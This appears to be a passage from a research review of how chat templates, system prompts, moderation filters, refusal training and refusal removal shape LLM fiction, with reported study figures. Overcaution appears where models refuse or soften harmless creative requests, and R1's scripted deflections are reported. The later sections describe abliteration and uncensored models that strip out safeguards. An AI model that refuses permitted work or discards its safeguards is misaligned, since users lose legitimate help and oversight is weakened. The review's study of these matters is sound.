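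These shares depend on the prompts used, and ten paraphrases of the plain request would presumably have given the prompt a much smaller share. Replies contained about 48 ideas on average, so strong and weak ideas largely cancelled out in the scores. Two replies with no idea in common could get the same score, so the 10.6 per cent for repeated runs doesn't mean that a model's replies were nearly alike.

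The ban on titles and colons shows how a formatting rule can affect variety by accident. Models obeyed it almost perfectly, and the share of ideas that appeared only once in the collection fell by 5.9 percentage points compared with the plain request. Some common ideas, such as building a miniature greenhouse, appeared more than 100 times in identical wording. Haase and colleagues conclude that restricting the syntax also restricted the ideas. But they counted two ideas as the same only when the wording matched, apart from capitals, spacing and final punctuation. Two greenhouse ideas with different titles would have counted as distinct, but could have become duplicates without the titles. At least part of the drop may therefore come from losing varied titles for the same idea.

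### Asking for different stories

Character names offer a simple test that is closer to fiction than listing uses for a bottle. Models reuse names such as Elara and Elias far more often than human writers do. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, write stories around sets of five pictures or words. With no instruction about names, the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories shared a name averaged 7.3 per cent.

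Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. The chance of a match rose by a statistically insignificant 1.1 percentage points, with increases in 13 of the 20 models. Banning the 20 names each model had used most worked much better, cutting the chance to about 1.6 per cent. However, the models then repeated other names instead. Gemma 3 27B named 44 characters Hemlock, and Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before the ban, called 78 of them Zorvath. The share of characters in English stories whose first names appear in official US records fell from 52 to 20 per cent, as models turned to invented names.

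Plots, too, seem to change little in response to a general request. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), models took turns writing stories. Each was shown all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and asked to write one as different as possible. A model's own stories became less alike, but the models' stories remained much closer to one another than to human stories, and overall diversity barely improved.

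One likely reason is that a fixed instruction pushes every reply in the same direction. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, got round this with a set of ten system prompts, from which a program picked one at random for each reply. With $K$ prompts, two replies share a prompt with probability $1/K$, so the average distance between replies is

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\,D_{\text{same}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) D_{\text{different}}$$

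where $D_{\text{same}}$ is the average distance between replies to the same prompt and $D_{\text{different}}$ the average between replies to different ones. With ten prompts, nine pairs in ten involve different prompts. If $D_{\text{same}}$ is 0.2 and $D_{\text{different}}$ is 0.4, the total is 0.38, nearly double what a single prompt gives. The gain disappears if all ten prompts lead to the same writing, however differently somebody has worded them.

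Chen and colleagues had a language model propose and revise prompts, and discarded those that produced poor replies. From the rest, they repeatedly picked the prompt whose replies differed most from replies to the default prompt and to the prompts already chosen. They tried the method on three small assistant models and four sets of tasks, which included stories, poems, speeches and some mathematics. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

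| Method | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Ten prompts, not optimized | 3.50 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| Ten prompts, optimized | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |
| Several answers with stated probabilities | 2.35 | 2.38 | 3.67 |

The last row is verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several candidate answers at once and its estimate of how likely each one is. Novelty here means distance from the default replies, so those replies score the minimum. About two thirds of the gain in diversity came from simply using ten different prompts, and the rest came from the elaborate selection. The prompts also worked on larger models. On one set of open-ended requests, they raised the diversity of Qwen3-32B's replies by 1.28 points and lowered their quality by only 0.11. No human readers judged the replies, so it is unclear how much of the difference a reader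 would notice.

### From the full chat template to a bare instruction

All of these experiments left the chat template in place or didn't examine its effect. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, kept the request the same and removed the template in steps:

1. The full template is the model's own chat template.
2. The fake template keeps that layout but replaces the special markers with invented ones that the model has never learned.
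3. The minimal dialogue has no markers, only the plain words "user" and "assistant" before each turn.
4. The bare instruction is the request and nothing else.

The study compared the full template with the bare instruction on five assistant models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. For the story tasks, each model wrote ten continuations for each of 512 openings, and the diversity score was the mean pairwise distance between the ten continuations. WritingPrompts contains story ideas from an online forum, while ROCStory and Story Cloze contain short everyday stories.

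| Model | WritingPrompts, template → bare | ROCStory, template → bare | Story Cloze, template → bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.328 → 0.420 | 0.192 → 0.385 | 0.202 → 0.379 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.524 → 0.616 | 0.392 → 0.555 | 0.398 → 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.313 → 0.429 | 0.176 → 0.374 | 0.179 → 0.370 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.370 → 0.482 | 0.211 → 0.467 | 0.194 → 0.388 |
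| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.355 → 0.456 | 0.260 → 0.372 | 0.253 → 0.367 |

Giving models the bare instruction without the chat template produced more varied stories in all 15 comparisons, and often doubled the diversity score on the short stories. Models also differed greatly from one another. On WritingPrompts, Tulu's stories with its template were more varied than those of any of the other four models without theirs. Qwen's full template includes a default system message that calls it a helpful assistant, so its comparison changes more than the format.

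The template gave the higher diversity score in four of 45 comparisons across all nine tasks, and all four were outside fiction. With it, Llama wrote more varied sentences from a given set of words, Tulu recommended more varied travel destinations, and Qwen produced more varied news and book recommendations.

Yun and colleagues tested the intermediate steps on three models and three tasks. Swapping the real markers for invented ones recovered only a little diversity. Plain role labels recovered somewhat more, but the replies were still much less diverse than with the bare instruction. The special markers therefore can't account for most of the effect, and any format that looks like a conversation seems to make replies less diverse.

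They argue that this happens because post-training teaches the model to associate this layout with certain ways of answering. As evidence, they measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities over the first 50 tokens of replies to 128 instructions. Entropy, which the Vendi Score also uses, is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread.

In the murderer's story, candidates with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent have an entropy of about 0.90. If the probabilities were 90, 8 and 2 per cent, the entropy would be 0.38. Entropy was lower with the template, so the model had fewer likely ways to begin. Raising the temperature increased diversity in both formats, but less with the template.

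This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Low entropy partly restates the finding that replies are similar, and high entropy has more than one possible cause. A model that receives a bare instruction may give some probability to a story, some to a second instruction and some to a comment on the first. It would then have many possible openings because the input doesn't specify the kind of text, regardless of how varied its stories are.

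For story writing, asking for creativity within the chat template closed little of the gap between the template and the bare instruction. With a Llama model of about 3 billion parameters, the WritingPrompts score was 0.329 with the ordinary template, 0.343 with an added request to be creative and 0.477 with the bare instruction. On ROCStory, the scores were 0.199, 0.226 and 0.377. The added request scored higher than the bare instruction on travel recommendations, but it cut the variety of book recommendations by more than half.

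### Better stories or a model off its track

An assistant model learns to answer inside its chat template, so an instruction without the template puts it in unfamiliar conditions. The diversity score of ten replies could then rise because they are ten different stories, or because three are stories, four are writing advice and the rest trail off into repetition.

Yun and colleagues did not score the quality of the stories, but they did test the general performance of a Llama model with 3 billion weights that they had fine-tuned themselves. On 805 general questions, a separate scoring model consistently rated answers written with the template higher than answers from the bare instruction. Without the template, the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 39 to 24 per cent, and the score on IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys explicit instructions,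 fell from 31 to 16 per cent. The model did better without the template at writing code and answering factual questions. Still, a model that obeys about half as many instructions will probably also stray from some story prompts.

In the same experiment, Yun and colleagues made a more revealing comparison by fine-tuning another copy of the model on the same data without a template, so that a bare instruction was its normal format.

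| Format in training → format in use | WritingPrompts diversity | ROCStory diversity | Story Cloze diversity | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template → template | 0.425 | 0.365 | 0.377 | 31% | 39% |
| Template → bare | 0.551 | 0.474 | 0.456 | 16% | 24% |
| Bare → bare | 0.526 | 0.398 | 0.391 | 31% | 44% |

The model trained without a template followed instructions as well as the one that had it in both training and use, and the scoring model rated its answers to the general questions higher. It kept about 80 per cent of the mismatched model's extra diversity on WritingPrompts, but only 31 per cent on ROCStory and 18 per cent on Story Cloze. Yun and colleagues describe its diversity as on par with that of the mismatched model, which is true of WritingPrompts but not of the short stories. Most of the added variety in the short stories depended on giving the model a format it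 had not trained on. The exact percentages don't deserve much weight because they come from only one small model and one training run per format.

*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) did score writing quality, but for a different change of format. Six models received the same creative request either whole or in pieces. Splitting the request lowered the share of requirements met from 85 to 74 per cent and the score for structure from 3.23 to 2.76 on a five-point scale, while originality rose by 0.08. Here, too, the less orderly format led to writing that was slightly more original but followed the user's request less closely.

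The off-task problem is easier to rule out when the model continues a story that has already begun. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) gave five assistant models 53 writing prompts, each with the first 20 tokens of a human-written story. They ran every prompt both as plain text to continue and inside the chat template. They added the openings because plain prompts without them often produced repetitive text or something other than a story, especially from base models.

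The template still reduced diversity in nearly every comparison. It also lowered the quality scores, which measured how closely the generated stories resembled human ones from the same forum. Yun and colleagues found the opposite with general questions. The different measures may explain this, since a scoring model trained on people's preferences can give a high score to a polished assistant's answer that looks nothing like a forum story. These results are the best evidence that the template narrows fiction even when the model stays on task. A writer who removes the template would do well to supply an opening, as with a base model.

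*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) replicates this result more broadly but in less detail. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models from the gpt-oss, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families to "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times each. With chat templates, most answers called time a river or a weaver. Without them, answers also called it a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. They plotted the spread of the answers but did not grade the metaphors.

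All three template studies used downloadable models released in 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how much the template matters for the strongest models of 2026. Users of hosted chatbots can't easily find out, because they normally can't remove the template.

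## How filters and refusals affect fiction

Filters and refusals can determine whether a user gets a story at all, while a system prompt or chat template affects how the model writes it. Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot for a story in a murderer's voice. The model may write the story only for an external filter to block it, or it may refuse, or it may make the murderer gentler than the user wanted. Running the same weights at home removes only the first problem.

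Some of these effects are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can test a filter on any text, including published scripts, and they can count refusals. Softening is harder to measure because someone has to judge what the story should have been like.

### What external filters block

In late 2023, ChatGPT displayed each reply in full and then checked it. If the filter flagged a reply, the interface either marked the text with an orange warning or removed it and showed a red notice. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tested how this filter would treat popular television. They collected synopses of 1,392 episodes from the first seasons of 100 widely watched American shows, replaced the characters' names with labels, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a script from each synopsis. They ran these scripts, along with 81 real ones from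 the same shows, through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 in 11 categories of unwanted content and flags it when a score passes that category's threshold.

The endpoint flagged 69.1 per cent of the real scripts, 18.6 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 17.2 per cent of GPT-4's, mainly for violence. It flagged half of the real scripts from shows rated TV-PG and 71 per cent of those from shows rated TV-14, although OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13. A flag did not always mean a ChatGPT user would lose the text, since the endpoint doesn't distinguish the orange warning from the red notice.

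Length, rather than softening by the models, could explain much of the gap between real and generated scripts. The real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while the prompt that Mahomed and colleagues chose produced scripts of about 576 words in a pilot test, which leaves far less room for a fight scene. A stronger sign of softening is that the endpoint flagged prompts containing detailed, scene-by-scene synopses more often than it flagged the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them. GPT-4 was probably leaving out some of the objectionable material. In some cases it apologized instead of writing a script. Apologies pass the filter easily, so refusals can partly explain a low flag rate.

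Genre also affected how often the endpoint flagged GPT-3.5 episodes. With age rating and other genres held constant, a horror label raised the chance of a flag by about 22 percentage points and a crime label raised it by 17, while a mystery label lowered it by 8.

In a broader audit, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested five moderation systems: OpenAI's endpoint, Google's moderation service, Jigsaw's Perspective, Llama Guard and a version of Claude instructed to moderate. Their seven collections of text included plot summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as harmless if the film was rated PG-13 or milder, or the episode TV-14 or milder. This standard is cautious because a summary usually contains less than the film does.

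They wanted to know whether filters make more mistakes on stories about some groups than about others. For group $i$, their measure is

$$\text{suppression}_i = \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmless, about group } i)}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Proebsting and colleagues compared how often filters flag harmless text about a particular group with how often they flag harmless text overall. If a filter flags 10 per cent of all harmless plots and 15 per cent of the harmless plots about disabled characters, the ratio is 1.5. The filters tended to flag harmless text too often for seven of the nine groups studied, all except straight people and Christians. The mistakes followed stereotypes. For example, filters tended to flag text about disability as self-harm and text about non-Christian religions as hateful. They handled the longer texts typical of AI writing better than short online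 posts, but were still likely to flag television violence that the age ratings allow.

The rates in both audits apply to the filters used at the time. The underlying problem is more lasting, because a classifier has to judge a stabbing in a plot summary with little information about why the story includes it.

### What stays in the downloaded weights

A filter can block questions that the model itself would answer. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on financial questions. Moonshot's own developer interface rejected 20 of them as "high risk", including six about Nintendo's annual report, which contains nothing politically sensitive. Kimi answered all 20 when the researchers sent them through another company's service.

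Chinese chat services also filter at more than one point. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) put 80 potentially sensitive questions to five services in March 2025, in English and in two forms of written Chinese. They intercepted the traffic between browser and server and found that services could block the question, the answer or the web search in between. Sometimes the server sent a nearly complete answer to the user's computer before the block took effect. In those cases the model had complied and the filter had blocked its answer, so a local copy of the same model would probably have answered.

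DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is censored in two ways. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), server filters in the official app interrupt or overwrite replies about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Downloading R1 avoids those filters, but Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that the weights DeepSeek distributes also produce censored replies.

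Researchers studying censorship in R1 started from topics that appear in an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They discarded questions that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept about 10,030 that R1 censored. Because this collection includes only censored questions, it can't show how often R1 censors. To measure the rate, they generated 30 new questions on each of 96 topics. R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the topics, and more than 90 per cent on 86 of them.

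R1 refused outright to answer only 2.7 per cent of the questions in the collection. For the others, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. The collection doesn't show how R1 handles fiction, but a novelist who asked for a scene in Tiananmen Square might get a patriotic paragraph where another model would refuse. When Naseh and colleagues translated the questions, R1 censored 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi.

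People who test a model at home can easily miss all this. The full R1 is too large for a laptop, so Fortune (2025) tried a version with eight billion weights on a MacBook Pro. It answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs, and it gave information about Xi Jinping that the online R1 had withheld. It still would not discuss whether Xi had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump. DeepSeek made the small "distilled" versions by training other developers' Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. Naseh and colleagues found that six of these censored between 0.15 and 0.30 per cent of the questions in their collection. Fortune had therefore changed the model as well as the filter, and most of the openness may have come from the change of model.

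Even DeepSeek's own large models differ in how much they censor. V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4 per cent of the collection. China Media Project (2025), citing figures from the monitoring project SpeechMap, reported that an updated R1 from May 2025 was the company's most strictly controlled release up to then.

Very little training can produce such behaviour. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. It also began to censor sensitive topics that the 30 examples had not mentioned. Ordinary training to refuse requests for real violence could similarly lead a model to refuse requests for fictional violence, although this experiment didn't test that.

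A model can also refuse less often without becoming less restricted. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B with 16 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The model answered all of them, but two answers were little more than scripted deflections and the rest closely followed the party's account. All the models in the study wrote neutrally about comparable Western events, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University. Counting only refusals would have made Qwen3.5-9B seem less restricted than earlier Qwen models.

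Omission is harder still for a reader to notice. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. On nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more keywords from the question than the answer did. Some of this gap may be normal, since reasoning often restates the question. Still, a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell what the model left out.

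### Comedians and other writers

The most detailed account of writers' own experience comes from comedy. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Love and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Each spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, completed questionnaires and joined a group discussion. The chatbots averaged 54.6 on an index of how well a tool supports creativity, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

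Several comedians could not get chatbots to write sexually suggestive material, dark humour or offensive jokes. One who writes dark comedy said that the chatbot "sort of thought I was going to commit suicide" and stopped producing anything. Another asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and received a statement about respect and inclusion. A third pointed out that the model did produce a monologue by a white man. Proebsting and colleagues later measured a similar pattern in filters, in which a rule meant to protect a group makes it harder to write about that group.

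The comedians mainly argued that moderation should come after drafting. They expected to write bad or offensive drafts, then cut or change whatever didn't belong on stage. "A writer is going to moderate themselves," one said. A chatbot that rejects the draft makes that decision before the writer can.

Nobody in the workshops used an unfiltered model, so the workshops can't show how much better one would have done. The comedians couldn't see whether a filter, refusal training or a system prompt had blocked their requests. Many of their complaints had little to do with censorship. They found the jokes bland and generic, and several attributed this to the model's lack of personal experience or knowledge of the audience, which removing refusals wouldn't supply. The chatbots also date from 2023, so the refusals the comedians encountered may no longer occur.

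Some writers have found it useful for a model to refuse harmless requests. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Zhu and Fan (2026) used system prompts to make GPT-4o decline such requests from 22 creative writers, including one for a plot outline. The model explained why the writer might do better without AI and suggested three other activities, such as visiting a café to observe people. One writer had planned to "just modify what the AI might give", but decided after the refusal to look for real experiences to draw on. Others found the refusals a nuisance, particularly when they already knew what they wanted to write.

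This is consistent with the comedians' experience. The refusals in Qin and colleagues' study were about the writer's reliance on AI, and the writer could still pursue any subject. Models refused the comedians' requests because of their subject matter. Designed refusals like those in Qin and colleagues' study are also easy to remove, since they exist only in the system prompt.

### Reasons for limiting fiction

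The strongest reason to limit fiction is that a story can contain material that readers could use to cause real harm. *The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role-playing game in which the Joker, Batman's enemy, gives detailed instructions for making a bomb. The instructions advance the plot, but a reader could also follow them. Exploring the Joker's philosophy and motives doesn't carry that risk and develops his character more.

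OpenAI's moderation endpoint made a similar distinction in 2023. Mahomed and colleagues inferred from the scores they collected that it flagged violence at a score of about 0.62, sexual content at about 0.53, and instructions for self-harm at only about 0.01. Scores in different categories may not be directly comparable, but thresholds this far apart suggest that OpenAI was much more willing to let through a violent scene by mistake than a usable method of self-harm.

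A company also doesn't know who is asking. The chatbot was wrong about the comedian, but similar sentences from someone else could have been a sign of danger. Other limits concern the people in the story. The system prompt for Claude Opus 5 steers it away from real public figures, so whether it will write a murder scene may depend more on who the victim is than on the murder itself.

Google leaves more of the decision to developers. According to Proebsting and colleagues, its moderation service scores text separately for religion, politics, finance, health, and war and conflict, as well as for violence and sex. A serious war novel could score highly in several of these categories, and the developer has to decide which scores, if any, should block text.

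Companies in China also have a legal reason to use filters. The country's rules for generative AI require services to "uphold the core socialist values" and not to produce content that may harm national security. Ablove and colleagues argue that companies add external filters because training alone is too unreliable to satisfy a legal requirement.

Many of the limits that writers dislike probably exist because companies train one general assistant for a very wide public, often with the aim of making it helpful, honest and harmless. Villains in fiction often have to lie, and Mirowski and colleagues note that people doing creative work may not want an honest assistant, or may have a different idea of harm.

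### How well models play villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether models play bad characters less well than good ones. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the personality traits of characters from a large collection of fictional scenes and place each character on one of four moral levels. They then chose 800 characters, 200 at each level. Each model received a description of the character and the scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor, then continued the scene.

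Other language models judged the results. They looked for places where the character's words, actions or thoughts didn't fit the description and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the total severity of the faults, $D_m$ is the severity of the worst one and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with two faults, of severity 3 and 1, who speaks eight times would score 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 1.2 = 3.9.

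| Moral level | Description | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | Virtuous and selfless, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoists | Self-serving and manipulative, though not necessarily malicious | 2.71 |
| 4. Villains | Intent on harm, such as Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

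Scores fell at every step from good characters to villains, but nearly three quarters of the decline came between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. The pattern held when Yi and colleagues changed the prompt from "you are" the character to "you are playing" the character. Letting models reason before they answered did not help; the average score for villains went from 2.59 to 2.57.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the scoring formula gives a bonus for longer parts, to offset their greater chance of error. Four extra turns add 0.6 points, about as much as the whole gap between paragons and villains. If villains tend to speak less than paragons in these scenes, the bonus could account for some of the gap.

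Yi and colleagues calculated the average deduction for each trait. Negative traits averaged 3.41, neutral ones 3.23 and positive ones 3.16. Of the villain traits they list as most heavily penalized, hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52) had the highest deductions. They argue that models fail here because these traits conflict directly with training to be honest and helpful.

The paper's figures only partly fit that explanation. Loyalty is a virtue, yet the average deduction was higher for loyal paragons (3.43) than for cruel villains (3.33), and it was 3.74 for the 23 loyal villains. The theory also doesn't easily explain why Roger of Conté, from *Alanna: The First Adventure*, was among the five villains with the highest deductions while Lilith, from *City of Glass*, was among the five with the lowest, since both are malicious, cruel and manipulative. Each character has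 several traits, so the average deduction for one trait can't show which trait the model got wrong.

One example of failure comes from a scene in a fantasy novel, in which the cunning queen Maeve tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious and calculating king. GLM-4.6, from a Chinese developer, wrote a tense exchange in which each probes the other for weakness. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve insults Erawan and he threatens to send her back "in pieces". The judges deducted 8 points from GLM-4.6's version and 16 from Claude's.

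Claude's version keeps the hostility but loses the deceit, so "softening" describes only part of the problem. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training may penalize deceptive language more heavily than general aggression. The model may also lack the skill, because a quarrel is easier to write than a conversation in which two liars each conceal what they want.

### Whether safer models did worse

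GLM-4.6 ranked first of 18 models for villains, with a score of 2.96, although it was only tenth on a popular leaderboard of general chatbot quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came tenth with 2.56, and Claude Opus 4.1 came sixteenth with 2.48, despite ranking near the top of the general leaderboard. Yi and colleagues conclude that models with strong safety training perform disproportionately poorly on villains.

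Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores provide some support for this. It scored higher than any other model on flawed-but-good characters, at 3.37, and its score for villains was 0.81 points lower, compared with an average drop of 0.52. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 had the two lowest villain scores. Most of the decline occurred between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, where Qwen3-Max lost 0.65 points and Grok 4 lost 0.56, while the two Claude models lost 0.48 and 0.45, close to the average of 0.43.

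Yi and colleagues classed the Claude models as highly aligned based on their reputation and did not measure any model's safety. To test the claim properly, they would need to compare each model's villain score with its refusal rate or some other measure of its safety training. The models also differ in size, training text and much else, any of which could affect how they write.

### More villains in the training data

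Tang and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment by varying the training data of a single model. They identified 21 villains among the 95 characters in a collection of role-play dialogue, then trained versions of LLaMA-3-8B on sets in which villains supplied 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent of the dialogue.

As the share of villain dialogue rose, the model improved steadily on tests of character knowledge, command of the character's style and grasp of negative social behaviour, but its scores for avoiding offensive and biased content fell. The safety scores came from multiple-choice questions about dialogue and the role-play scores from a standard benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show how much more a reader would enjoy the villains or how often the model would say something dangerous in a scene.

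The trade-off between safety and role-play is probably not fixed, since a model can apparently learn to keep much of a villain's character without giving dangerous instructions. Tang and colleagues also developed a training method that puts more weight on safety when a request closely matches a villain's dangerous side, as when a player asks the Joker about bombs. Models trained this way scored higher on safety than those trained with other methods, and their role-play was about as good or slightly better. Further training on high-risk scenes made the model safer still but slightly worse at role-play.

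### Refusal training or general politeness

Neither villain study isolates the effect of refusal training. Yi and colleagues tested only assistant models, which had learned an agreeable manner as well as refusals. The large drop at the egoist level suggests that the agreeable manner is the cause. A vain colleague who takes credit for someone else's work breaks no safety rule, so a model has little reason to refuse the part. If it plays him as considerate, the more likely cause is that it has learned to be considerate everywhere.

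Tang and colleagues changed several things at once, because villain dialogue gives a model practice with sarcasm, threats, selfish motives and the speech of particular characters as well as with cruelty. Any of these could improve a villain without affecting refusals. A useful control would have been to train on the same amount of dialogue from rude but harmless characters. If dialogue from a bad-tempered innkeeper improved the model's portrayal of the Joker as much as dialogue from another murderer did, politeness would be a better explanation than refusals.

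The more direct test is to give the same characters to an assistant model and to a refusal-removed copy of it. The copy keeps most of the assistant's habits, so better villains would suggest that refusals were a cause, while villains that are no better would suggest that the cause was the rest of post-training or the model's skill at writing. The same comparison could help explain softened summaries of crimes and the muted conflict in stories by post-trained models. It would need to include egoists as well as murderers, because a model that has stopped refusing may still be unable to write a convincing hypocrite.

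## What else changes when refusals are removed from a model

Asking an assistant model and a refusal-removed copy to write the same villains would isolate the effect of refusals only if the models had no other differences. People who sell or share uncensored models tend to assume they have none. The available tests mostly contradict this assumption, although the side effects are small in some models and nobody has looked for them in fiction.

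### How common uncensored models are

People who want an uncensored model can usually download one instead of making it themselves. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories (download pages) on Hugging Face whose names, tags or descriptions contained terms such as "uncensored". By September 2025, users had downloaded models from them about 43 million times, slightly more than they had downloaded one popular ordinary model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count may include some interactive fiction models with their refusals intact.

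Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0 per cent of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. The September 2025 preprint reported 74.1 and 18.8 per cent. The study included only five unmodified models, so it compares two groups rather than each model before and after modification. "Uncensored" is a relative term, since the modified models failed to comply with at least a fifth of the requests in both versions. They complied least with requests for biased material, so a writer might still have trouble getting them to write a bigoted narrator.

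10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 redistributions, mostly compressed copies for home computers, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The number of originals published each month rose from about 89 to about 338 after software that automates most of the work appeared in November 2025.

The difference between the two counts doesn't measure growth, because Sokhansanj's count includes both originals and copies, and any repository with a matching keyword. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the 17,727 repositories from its own searches and rejected about 30 per cent as false positives.

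Nobody knows how much fiction these models write. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) notes that developers can't see what people ask a model that runs on the user's own computer. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on these models. Some were for role-play and storytelling, but general chatbots were the largest group at 37 per cent. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious.

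### Retraining and editing

People who retrain a model on compliant answers often build the training set by removing refusals from existing data. The model can also learn anything else the remaining answers have in common, including their prose style.

Abliteration edits a model's weights directly so that the model no longer uses the refusal direction in its activations. It doesn't require training the model to imitate new answers. Some makers combine abliteration with such training or blend several models together.

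*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, so describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. These directions share a large common component, and removing a direction drawn from all of them suppressed refusals of all kinds. An edit aimed at one kind of refusal may therefore weaken others.

### What a clean removal would look like

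Sokhansanj calls the modifications "surgical" and argues that they leave performance on harmless tasks about the same, though the 50 requests in the study were all unsafe. To test the claim that removal takes away refusals and nothing else, it helps to write down what it predicts. Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $\theta'$ the altered ones and $R$ the set of all refusals. For any reply $y$ that is not a refusal, a clean removal would give

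$$\pi_{\theta'}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - \pi_\theta(R \mid x)}$$

After a clean removal, the altered model would write what the original writes when it doesn't refuse, in the same proportions. Suppose that in 100 runs the original refuses to write a murder story 20 times, writes a confession 60 times and a detective story 20 times. The altered model should then produce about 75 confessions and 25 detective stories in 100 runs.

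The formula can't be used when the original model always refuses, because the denominator is zero and there are no original stories to compare with. If the original always answers a request, the denominator is 1 and removing refusals shouldn't change the replies at all. Such requests are therefore the clearest test, since any difference must be a side effect.

### Stock predictions with nothing to refuse

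*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) used a request of this kind. The model plays the research director of an investment fund. It receives four analysts' reports and the transcript of a debate, then bets on whether a company's shares will rise or fall. It also gives its confidence, a list of risks and a one-sentence "confession" of what counts against its decision.

Fafuła tested a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model, each in its original form and in a refusal-removed version by the same maker. Each of the four models judged 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange in each of 18 weeks, five times over, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused. Whether a share price rises or falls in a given week is close to a coin flip, so a steady difference between two versions reflects inclination rather than skill.

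| Measure | Gemma: change after editing | Qwen: change after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that shares would rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Concessive words per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |

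The rise in optimism is the firmest result. Fafuła registered the prediction before collecting the data, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and from 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. Both versions were given identical reports, and the edited ones were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market can't explain the difference.

The results on doubt need more caution. Fafuła had also predicted that editing would reduce the share of decisions with very low confidence, but hardly any decision from any version fell below the chosen threshold. Fafuła had also planned to fix a list of uncertainty words before the run, but drew it up afterwards. The edited models used fewer words such as "risk" and "doubt" but more words such as "although" and "despite". For Gemma, the increase was larger than the decrease, so its confessions contained slightly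 more hedging overall.

The largest shift appeared only in Qwen. The original version chose the shortest time horizon, one week, in about 95 per cent of its decisions, and the edited version did so in about 55 per cent. Both versions of Gemma chose it almost every time.

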